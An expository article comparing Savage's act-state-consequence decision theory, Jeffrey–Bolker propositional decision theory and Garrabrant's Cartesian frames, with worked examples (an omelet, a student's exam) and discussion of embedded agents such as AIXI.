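# Cartesian frames compared with Savage's and Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

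## Decision matrices and agents that are part of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, reasons about which action to choose without knowing exactly how each would turn out. The standard account since the 1950s has been Savage's theory, in which the American statistician Leonard Savage described a choice with three kinds of object: acts, states of the world and consequences. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a rival theory that needs only one kind. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the Cartesian frame, which keeps a division between the agent and everything else but lets the modeller draw it in more than one place. All three are easiest to understand by starting with the decision matrix, a table that most decision theorists use whether or not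 they accept Savage's theory.

### The omelet

In Savage's own example, a man comes in after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelet. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl and for some reason must be used now or wasted. He can break it into the bowl with the other five, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without looking. Jeffrey (1977) retells the story in *Savage's Omelet* and writes that the book it comes from "made Bayesian decision theory respectable". Bayesian theories represent an agent's uncertainty as probabilities.

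The sixth egg is either good or rotten, and what happens depends on that and on what the man does.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is something the man can do. Each column is a way the rest of the situation could be, and the columns must cover every possibility without overlapping. Each cell holds the result of combining its row with its column, and here all six results differ. Johanna Thoma introduces the same kind of table with a decision about whether to live on a boat. She describes the columns, a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one, as conditions that are out of her control but matter for what she should do.

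A decision matrix should include the features of the world that are relevant to the choice and leave out the rest. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, points out that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should include the weather, because the choice is sensitive to the chance of rain, but should ignore dust storms on Mars, which don't affect it. A table of every feature of the world would include everything relevant, but nobody could fill it in.

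No row of the omelet table is best in both columns, so the table alone does not settle what to do. The man also needs a probability for each column, which measures how confident he is that the egg is good or rotten, and a utility for each cell, which measures how much he wants that result. The standard rule is to multiply each utility in a row by the probability of its column, add up the products to get the row's expected utility, and choose the row with the highest expected utility.

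Suppose he assigns a utility of 10 to the six-egg omelet, 9 to the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, 8 to the plain five-egg omelet, 7 to each of the other two results and 0 to the ruined bowl. If he thinks the chance of a rotten egg is one in ten, the expected utility is 9 for the bowl, 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing the egg away. At one in five, the bowl drops to 8 and the saucer is better at 8.6. The two are equal at one in eight, and throwing the egg away is best only when the chance exceeds two thirds.

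The 8 for a five-egg omelet means that the man is indifferent between that omelet and a gamble with an 80% chance of the six-egg omelet and a 20% chance of the ruined bowl. It is not an amount of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates how such numbers are assigned with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the man could multiply every utility by four and add one without changing the ranking of the rows.

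Bradley adds that standard decision theory does not require anyone to set out a decision as a matrix. It recommends a row once someone has set out a matrix and can assign the probabilities and utilities. Where nobody can, Bradley considers the theory inapplicable rather than false.

### Three accounts of what the table contains

Savage treats states, consequences and acts as different kinds of thing. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that assigns a six-egg omelet to the state where the egg is good and a ruined bowl to the state where it is rotten. Savage assigns probabilities to states and sets of states, and utilities to consequences, while the person's preferences rank acts. He showed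 that if those preferences meet certain conditions, one can recover both the probabilities and the utilities from them. The states must also be independent of the act, so what the man does with the egg must neither affect whether it is rotten nor be evidence about it.

Jeffrey and Bolker treat states, acts and outcomes all as propositions, things that can be true or false, such as "the egg is rotten", "I break the egg into the bowl" and "there is a six-egg omelet". Any proposition can have a probability and a value. Its value is roughly the average value of the ways in which it could come true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Jeffrey argues for this approach on the grounds that a human agent is part of nature, so his acts are ingredients in the states of nature, and he complains that Savage treats acts and events "dualistically".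 One can still draw the omelet table in Jeffrey's theory, with propositions for its rows and columns and their conjunctions in the cells, but the theory does not depend on it.

A Cartesian frame is a decision table without the numbers. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls it "a generalized decision matrix". It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of columns for the environment, and an evaluation map that takes an option and a column to the resulting world. The omelet example gives a frame with three options, two columns and six worlds. Garrabrant's original *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* states that probabilities, utilities and any rule for choosing are later additions, since the aim is to work out what an agent could do before asking what it will or should do. The word "frame" reflects the idea that the division into agent and environment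 is one of many ways to divide the same set of worlds. A company can be a single agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the company belongs to the environment.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

A problem Garrabrant worked on earlier helps explain why anyone would want to move that line. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

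Their theoretical model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning machine. At each step AIXI outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and each extra bit in a program's length halves that program's weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing well afterwards. This amounts to a decision matrix in which the rows are complete plans for what to do after every possible history and the columns are programs. Each cell holds the sequence of observations and rewards that a plan would get from a program. The weights serve as probabilities and the summed rewards as utilities.

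Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so it appears in none of the environments that form its columns. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it "a Cartesian dualist", since nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. If one AIXI meets another, its environment includes something that no program can reproduce. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes, the true environment is then outside the class that AIXI considers, so guarantees that assume the true environment is among the columns do not apply.

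Emmy has several overlapping difficulties. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The first problem for a decision matrix is its rows, which list the possible actions. Alexei can compare what a function would return for different inputs, but Emmy will take only one action, which is itself a fact about the world, and it is unclear what she would compare it with.

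Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. If it then calculates the expected value of taking the five by conditioning on taking it, it divides zero by zero.

An agent that works by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and the ten otherwise. If it finds a proof with x equal to 5 and y equal to 0, it takes the five. The statement is then true, because the agent gets 5 and does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional is true when its first half is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove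 this about itself. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. This cannot happen in a decision matrix, because whoever draws up the table also fills in the row that the agent will not choose.

Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair to AIXI, which was to predict its actions by the same rules as its observations. This is close to Jeffrey's decision to count acts among the propositions, but the modified agent can fail to predict even simple rewards. When the reward merely copies the action just taken, there are sequences of actions for which the probability the agent gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero, whereas the original AIXI's never drops below a fixed positive level. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they sum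 to one lets it learn environments that contain no randomness. The failure is a worst case, because Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself. They think more highly of an earlier proposal that widens the list of environments to include agents of AIXI's own kind, though such an agent still needs unlimited computing power.

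### Where the columns stop

Savage's omelet table has Alexei's structure. Its columns describe the egg but not the man who chooses the row. Savage listed the entire past, present and future history of the universe among the things a person might be uncertain about, and a column that complete would include what the man does with the egg. But in a column where he throws the egg away, the cell for breaking it into the bowl can't be filled in, because he can't do both. The columns therefore have to stop short of describing the agent, and whoever builds the table has to decide where they stop.

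Deciding what goes in the rows and what goes in the columns is trivial with an egg. It is less so in another of Demski and Garrabrant's cases, in which two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. When one robot is deciding what to do, the other's behaviour could go in the columns, as a fact about the environment, or in the rows, because whatever the first robot decides, the second decides too. Demski and Garrabrant say the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around oneself.

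Jeffrey's theory can give an agent beliefs and values without first drawing a boundary between her and her environment. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts this in the theory's favour. It argues that a framework for an agent inside the world should include every proposition she can entertain, including those about herself, and should not make her consider things she takes to be impossible. It judges the Jeffrey–Bolker theory better than Savage's on both counts. Garrabrant instead makes the separation part of the frame. Within any one frame the agent is as separate from its environment as Alexei is from his game, but a modeller can put another frame on the same worlds. Savage starts from a fixed set of states, so this choice does not arise in his theory.

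## Savage's theory: acts as functions from states to consequences

The omelet calculation started with a probability and a set of utilities and ended with a ranking of three acts. Savage's theorem instead starts with a person's ranking of acts and derives probabilities and utilities from it, so it offers a way to measure belief and desire as well as an argument for the expected-utility rule.

In symbols, S is the set of states, exactly one of which is true, C is the set of consequences, and f(s) is the consequence that an act f assigns to the state s. The person ranks the acts, and Savage imposes six conditions, or axioms, on the ranking, with a seventh when there are infinitely many consequences. If the ranking meets them, there is exactly one probability function P on S, and a utility function u on C, such that the person prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher expected utility:

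EU(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s))

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

People don't normally think in this order. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that the man with the egg would first ask himself how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and then rank the three acts on that basis. But a ranking is simpler than a set of numbers, and if the axioms are requirements of rationality, they give even someone who doubts that beliefs come in degrees a reason to use probabilities.

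### Why three acts are too few

Suppose the man prefers using the saucer to using the bowl, and prefers using the bowl to throwing the egg away. With the earlier utilities, where the ruined bowl had a utility of 0, this ranking fits any probability of a rotten egg between 1/8 and 3/11. If the ruined bowl had a utility of 5, the same ranking would fit any probability between 1/3 and 1/2. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the man trusts the egg and dreads ruining the omelet, or distrusts the egg and doesn't much mind ruining it.

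Savage's solution is to have the person rank far more acts than he will ever choose among. The first axiom, P1, requires this ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if he ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, then he ranks f at least as high as h.

### Measuring belief with bets

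If someone would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than win the same prize when it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage uses such preferences to define what it means to think one event, or set of states, more probable than another. Given two consequences, one better than the other, a person thinks event E more probable than event F if she prefers the act that gives the better consequence when E holds and the worse one otherwise to the act that gives the better consequence when F holds and the worse one otherwise.

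Savage compares consequences using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One consequence is better than another if the person prefers its constant act. Savage needs three more axioms to use her bets to define which of two events is more probable. P3 requires her to rank consequences the same way given any event, except events she is certain will not happen. P4 requires that her preference between betting on E and betting on F not depend on the size of the prize. P5 requires that she not be indifferent among all acts, because if she were, her bets would not show which events she thinks more probable.

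These axioms only order events from less to more probable. To get numerical probabilities, Savage adds P6, which says that if a person prefers g to f, then for any consequence, however good or bad, the states can be divided into finitely many events so small that attaching that consequence to any one of them would not reverse the preference. This requires infinitely many states, which repeated coin tosses can supply. Suppose the man is equally willing to bet on each of the eight possible sequences of three tosses. If he would rather bet on the egg being rotten than on one sequence, but would rather bet on two sequences than on the egg, his probability for a rotten egg lies between 1/8 and 1/4. With ten tosses, the same method would give his probability to within a thousandth.

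Utilities come from comparing an act with a gamble, which in Savage's terms is also an act. The gamble that fixed the man's utility for a plain five-egg omelet at 8 gives the six-egg omelet on an event of probability 0.8 and the ruined bowl otherwise. The plain omelet he compares it with is a constant act.

He can't perform any of the acts in these comparisons. To bet a six-egg omelet on the egg being rotten, he would need an act that makes a good six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good. To get the plain five-egg omelet in every state, he would have to leave out a good egg without wasting it. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the first kind of result miraculous. In their 2017 paper, they argue that the man must be able to imagine the miracle and also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that might actually happen.

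Constant acts also make the probabilities unique, as the omelet table shows. Suppose the chance of a rotten egg is 1/5, so that the bowl, the saucer and throwing the egg away have expected utilities of 8, 8.6 and 7.2. Now change the chance to 1/2, multiply every utility in the good-egg column by 1.6 and multiply every utility in the rotten-egg column by 0.4. The expected utilities do not change. The same rescaling works for every act, as long as a consequence can be worth more in one state than in another. A constant act rules it out, because a plain five-egg omelet would now be worth 12.8 with a good egg and 3.2 with a rotten one, and the theory assumes that it is worth the same in both. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann both recognised that without this assumption Savage's probabilities and utilities would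 no longer be unique. *State-Dependent Utilities* also traces a puzzle that Savage found, about coarser and finer descriptions of one decision, to constant acts, since two equivalent descriptions can treat different acts as constant.

### Composite acts and the sure-thing principle

The remaining axiom, P2, uses acts that Savage builds from other acts. For any acts f and g and any event E, the composite act "f on E, g off E" has the consequences of f in the states where E holds and those of g in all other states. Gaifman and Liu call this operation cut-and-paste and note that Savage takes for granted that the result is always an act.

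In the omelet problem the man would most like to break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten. This is a composite of two acts that he can perform, but he can't perform the composite, because he doesn't know which condition the egg is in. (Garrabrant uses the ability to carry out such composites to define what an agent can observe.)

P2, the sure-thing principle, concerns pairs of acts that have the same consequences outside some event. Four composite acts from the omelet problem illustrate it.

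| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl if good, throw away if rotten | six-egg omelet | five-egg omelet |
| Saucer if good, throw away if rotten | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet |
| Bowl in both cases | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Saucer if good, bowl if rotten | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |

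The top two acts differ only when the egg is good, and there they differ in the same way as the bottom two. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers the first act to the second to prefer the third to the fourth, since what two acts have in common can't be a reason to prefer either. Savage also uses the principle to define preference given an event. A person prefers one act to another given E if she prefers it when both are altered outside E so that they agree there. P2 guarantees that it doesn't matter what they agree on. The man can perform only the third of the four acts in the table. The fourth would have him inspect the egg if it is good and break it straight into the bowl if it is rotten.

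Although the principle seems obvious, many people violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, she can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so under the sure-thing principle the amount they pay on those tickets should not affect which option people prefer.

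Savage's defenders usually say that the theory concerns how people ought to choose, so how they actually choose is irrelevant. But Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that Savage's case for the postulates itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Another defence is to describe the consequences more carefully. In the first choice, the person who draws ticket 1 gets nothing after taking a risk she could have avoided, which may be worse than simply getting nothing. If these are two consequences, her preferences no longer violate the principle. But there must then be a constant act that assigns "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk" to all hundred tickets, even though an act that pays nothing whatever happens involves no risk.

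### The rectangular field

The philosopher John Broome gave the name "rectangular field assumption" to the requirement that the person rank every function from states to consequences. The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions. The man can choose three of them. If he knew whether the egg was good, he could also carry out the six composites, for a total of nine. Each of the other 27 assigns at least one state a consequence that none of his acts could produce in that state. All six constant acts are among the 27, because no consequence appears in both columns of his table.

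The number of acts grows quickly. Adding a single coin toss to the omelet problem gives four states and 1,296 acts. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) gives the example of ten states and ten consequences, which produce ten billion acts. He describes the full ranking as a recipe that covers every decision the person could face. Each actual decision offers a subset of these acts, and she should take the highest-ranked one. The theory doesn't represent how she comes to believe that those acts are available to her.

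Savage can't avoid the impossible acts by choosing vaguer consequences, because other parts of the theory need precise ones. P3 requires that the order of consequences not depend on the state. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and prefers lemonade when it is hot and cocoa when it is cold. Her preferences violate P3 if the consequences are "I drink lemonade" and "I drink cocoa", so the consequences have to be things like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then the rectangular field includes an act with that consequence even in states where it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, since more detailed consequences make it less plausible that anyone could rank all the functions.

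Savage ran into the problem in one of his own examples, about a woman who has to buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit before she knows where her friends will hold a picnic. He recognised that owning a racket could not be a consequence, because its value depends on the location. The consequences should instead be things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. As Gaifman and Liu observe, under the constant act for the swim, she then enjoys it even in the state where she is sitting on the beach with the racket. Replacing every consequence with an equivalent sum of money would avoid this, since one can win $50 in any state. But they think it would give up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate consequences other than money.

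### Rain and war

Jeffrey objects that the ranking can require an agent to give up her beliefs about what causes what. Suppose the states include rain and dry weather, and the consequences include nuclear war and peace. The rectangular field then contains an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and peace if it does not. The agent believes that tomorrow's weather has nothing to do with whether there is a war. To treat this act as something she could do, she would have to suppose that she can make war depend on rain, and she might then think quite differently about both. Her ranking of the act would reflect the beliefs and values she would have in that situation, but Savage wants to use it to measure the ones she has now.

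This is more serious than the fact that nobody will ever offer her such an act. Nobody will offer most of us a million-dollar bet on a coin toss either, but we can imagine one without changing our beliefs about coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that some philosophers, including James Joyce, regard nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result.

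### Replies

One reply is that the ranking is only a measuring device. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the assumption in this way, arguing that an ideally rational person could compare any two hypothetical decisions, even though few would ever be available, and that adding hypothetical acts need not change how she ranks the real ones. That much is correct, since the man could rank all 36 functions and leave his original three in the same order. But one such ranking fits a 1/5 chance of a rotten egg and another fits a 2/5 chance, and we could not tell which he has from his ranking of the original three acts. The probabilities depend on the hypothetical rankings, so it matters whether he really has them.

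Aumann raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), using the example of a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin landing heads. He bets on her survival, because the money would be worthless to him if she died. By Savage's definition, this would show that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads, although he thinks they are equally likely. Savage replied that he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and still coming back to her husband in good health. This keeps the theory consistent, but the husband must then rank an outcome that would take a miracle. In a new preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage wrote that the part of the book containing the postulates would need no radical revision, though he would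 now add less formal arguments for the same conclusion.

Gaifman and Liu try to get the result from fewer acts. They replace the assumption that every consequence has a constant act with the much weaker assumption that there are two constant acts, one of which the person prefers to the other. In the omelet problem, these could be leaving things as they are and receiving $100 whatever the egg is like. Bets between these two are enough to fix the probabilities. An omelet's utility can then be found using an act that produces it only in states where it is possible. For example, if the chance of a rotten egg is 1/5, the man might be indifferent between a 4% chance of $100 and an act that gives him a plain five-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and changes nothing otherwise. On a scale where leaving things as they are is 0 and the $100 is 1, the omelet then has a utility of 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2.

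Ignoring the coin tosses, he now has 25 functions to rank, counting his five acts and their composites, and none of them assigns a good omelet to the state in which the egg is rotten. Savage's assumption would require 64 functions, because the two new consequences bring the total to eight. Gaifman and Liu prove their result only for acts with finitely many consequences. They consider this enough because they think a decision theory needs to handle only choices among finitely many options. Their 2017 paper also drops Savage's requirement that any infinite sequence of events can be combined into a single event, which had forced him to assume at least as many states as there are real numbers. Savage found that requirement peculiar and kept it only because his proof needed it.

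This answers the complaint about constant acts but not Jeffrey's objection, because the person must still rank every composite of the acts she has. A head of state who could start a war or keep the peace, whatever the weather, would also have to rank the act that brings war if it rains and peace if it does not. She might be able to carry out that act by waiting to see whether it rains, but she must rank it even if she has to decide before she knows the weather and so can't carry it out.

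## Jeffrey–Bolker theory: acts as propositions

In Jeffrey's theory the head of state ranks propositions that she already thinks could be true, such as "it rains and there is a war" or "it rains or there is peace". She does not have to rank an act that makes war depend on the weather. She can combine simple propositions using "not", "and" and "or" without ever supposing that rain causes war. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

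### One algebra for belief and value

One can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so "it rains" is the set of all rainy worlds. "Not" gives the worlds outside a set, "and" gives the worlds in both of two sets, and "or" gives the worlds in at least one. A collection of propositions is a Boolean algebra if applying these operations to its members always gives another member. Jeffrey and Bolker use a single algebra for acts, states and outcomes, so each proposition in it has both a probability and a desirability, Jeffrey's word for its value.

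How good rain would be depends on what else would be true if it rained, so Jeffrey defines desirability as an average. Take any list of propositions p₁ to pₙ that divides p into the different ways it could be true, so that exactly one of them is true whenever p is. Then

Des(p) = the sum, over all i, of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true, which equals P(pᵢ) divided by P(p).

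Acts belong to the same algebra, so the same formula gives their value. In *The Logic of Decision*, as quoted by Herrmann, Jeffrey defines acts as the propositions that are "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

### A student and an exam

The difference from Savage is clearest when an act changes the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who is wondering whether to study. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. Suppose he values the four possibilities like this:

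| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 |

Studying is worse for him by 10 in either column. But suppose he has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. The desirability of studying is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and the desirability of not studying is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. He should study, although not studying is better in both columns.

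Savage's theory doesn't allow this table, because the columns depend on the act. If the student used the same probability of passing for both rows, not studying would come out ahead by 10 whatever that probability was. To apply Savage's theory, he would need columns that studying does not affect, such as whether he would pass without preparation.

In his proofs, Bolker calculated desirability another way, using v, the product of a proposition's desirability and its probability. Suppose the student thinks he is as likely to study as not.

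| | Probability | Desirability | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.40 | 90 | 36 |
| Study and fail | 0.10 | −10 | −1 |
| Don't study and pass | 0.15 | 100 | 15 |
| Don't study and fail | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Like probability, v adds up over propositions that can't both be true, but it can be negative, which makes it a signed measure. The desirability of any proposition is its v divided by its probability. For "I study" this gives 35 ÷ 0.5 = 70, as before. For "I pass", which is not an act, it gives 51 ÷ 0.55, or about 93.

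Instead of dividing the possibilities into passing and failing, the student could divide them by whether the exam is easy or hard. Suppose that, if he studies, the two are equally likely, and that his chance of passing is 0.95 on an easy exam and 0.65 on a hard one. His overall chance of passing is still 0.8. Studying is worth 85 if the exam is easy and 55 if it is hard, which again averages to 70. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* states the general result that the formula holds for any partition, meaning any set of propositions of which exactly one is true. So in Jeffrey's theory a person can divide up a problem however he likes, as long as his probabilities and desirabilities are consistent with each other.

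### No final outcomes

Desirability appears on both sides of Jeffrey's formula, since the value of a proposition depends on the values of the ways it could be true. In Bolker's version of the theory, this averaging never ends in outcomes too specific to divide, because he assumes that the algebra is atomless, meaning that any proposition in it, apart from the impossible one, can be divided into narrower propositions that are also in it. For example, the student could pass with a high mark or barely pass, and he could barely pass while a tossed coin lands heads or while it lands tails. A set that contains a single world can't be divided, so Bolker's algebra contains no proposition that describes a world completely.

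The 90 for studying and passing is therefore also an average, and it depends on the student's beliefs as well as his desires. Broome makes the same point about one of Savage's consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how much she minds cramp depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. Savage needs consequences whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Broome thinks people can often draw a workable distinction between consequences and uncertain prospects in practice, and that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for consequences, but he doesn't want a theory to take the distinction for granted.

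Herrmann thinks philosophers have exaggerated the importance of the missing worlds. One can still recover a utility function on single worlds, as Jeffrey did in a 1977 paper, and treat a proposition's desirability as an average over the worlds in which it is true. The worlds then have values even though none of them is a proposition that the agent ranks.

### Averaging and impartiality

Like Savage, Bolker starts from a ranking and derives probabilities and utilities from it. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy a continuity condition that rules out sudden jumps. Two further axioms play the roles that the sure-thing principle and P4 play in Savage's theory.

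The first axiom is averaging. Suppose A and B can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" below A and above B. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must rank "A or B" equal to both. It would be odd to think a proposition better than every way it could come true. For example, someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "I visit one or the other" in between.

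The averaging axiom also keeps propositions with zero probability out of the ranking. If B had zero probability, "A or B" would be as good as A, which violates the axiom when A is better than B. Bolker advised leaving out anything the agent considers impossible. An agent that is certain it will take the ten-dollar bill therefore can't rank taking the five.

This axiom requires much less than the sure-thing principle. It is compatible with the student's preferences, since 70 lies between 90 and −10, and 30 lies between 100 and 0. It doesn't directly conflict with the preferences in Allais's example either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

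Herrmann gives an example where the two theories differ. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week. Two acts both bring nuclear war if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, one brings the billion dollars and the other brings fine weather. Savage's theory requires him to prefer the act that could bring the money. In Jeffrey's theory, he can prefer "there is a nuclear war or fine weather next week" to "there is a nuclear war or I receive a billion dollars". He thinks a war is much more likely than the money, so if he learned that the second proposition was true, he would expect a war. The coin gives war the same probability in both of Savage's acts, whereas joining two propositions with "or" in Jeffrey's theory leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

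The second axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the student doesn't know which day the exam is, and doesn't mind whether it is on Monday or Tuesday, but would be delighted if the university cancelled it. If he thinks Monday is less likely than Tuesday, he should prefer "the exam is on Monday or cancelled" to "the exam is on Tuesday or cancelled", because the first leaves a larger share of the probability for cancellation. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1 for Monday, 0.3 for Tuesday and 0.2 for cancellation, and he values either day at 0 and cancellation at 100, the two propositions are worth about 67 and 40. If he is indifferent between them, he must think the two days equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition he uses, as long as he is not indifferent between it and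 the other two. If the test with "cancelled" shows that he thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely, the test with "on Saturday" must show the same, even if he would hate a Saturday exam.

Few people would think of this axiom unless they already had the theory in mind. Jeffrey admitted as much, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome agrees that explaining an axiom with the theory it is supposed to support is unsatisfactory, but he points out that Savage's P4 has the same defect, since the reason for trusting bets as a test of probability is that people should value them by their expected utility.

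### Two students with the same preferences

Bolker (1967) states the theorem in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. If the algebra is atomless and complete (it also contains "or" statements with infinitely many parts) and the ranking satisfies the axioms, then there are a probability P and a signed measure v such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when v(A)/P(A) > v(B)/P(B).

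But there is usually more than one such pair. For example, multiplying each of the student's probabilities by 0.5 + Des/100 and dividing the corresponding desirability by the same factor gives another.

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.40 | 90 | 0.56 | 64.3 |
| Study and fail | 0.10 | −10 | 0.04 | −25 |
| Don't study and pass | 0.15 | 100 | 0.225 | 66.7 |
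| Don't study and fail | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |

The new probabilities also add up to 1, and v has not changed. The new desirabilities put every proposition in the same order as the old ones, including the two acts, which are now worth 58.3 and 37.5. But the first student thinks he has a 0.3 chance of passing if he doesn't study, while the second thinks he has a chance of about 0.56. No ranking of the propositions in the algebra can distinguish the two students, because the second is more optimistic but cares less about good results, and these differences cancel out in every comparison.

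Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the possible changes of this kind. If P and v represent a ranking, then so do P′ = cv + dP and v′ = av + bP, as long as ad − bc is positive, every new probability is positive and the total is 1. In the example, a is 1, b is 0, c is 0.01 and d is 0.5. This change is possible only if every proposition in the algebra has a desirability above −50, because a proposition at −50 or below would get a zero or negative probability. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, some proposition rules out a change of this kind however small c is, so c must be 0. The probability is then unique, and only the zero point and unit of desirability are arbitrary, as in Savage's theory. Broome complains that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes a person's preferences unbounded in this sense.

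Savage gets a unique probability because his agent also ranks bets. He could distinguish the two students by asking whether they would rather win a prize for passing without studying or for failing without studying. Jeffrey's agent ranks a bet only if she thinks she might be in a position to make it, so Jeffrey has fewer preferences to work with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of a unique probability may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored the theory, since many of them believe that only preferences show up in behaviour and want to infer beliefs from them. James Joyce thinks the result is right, because reasonable conditions on a person's preferences shouldn't be enough to determine exactly what she believes. To get a unique probability, he proposes adding axioms about which propositions the agent considers more likely than others. Richard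 Bradley has shown that one can instead add propositions of the form "if A, then B" to the algebra, with some extra axioms for them.

### The framework and the rule

The algebra, the probabilities and the desirabilities describe what the student believes and wants. The rule that he should perform the act with the highest desirability is a separate assumption, and people who accept it are evidential decision theorists. Jeffrey accepted it when he wrote *The Logic of Decision*, and because the framework and the rule appeared together, many objections to the rule look like objections to the framework.

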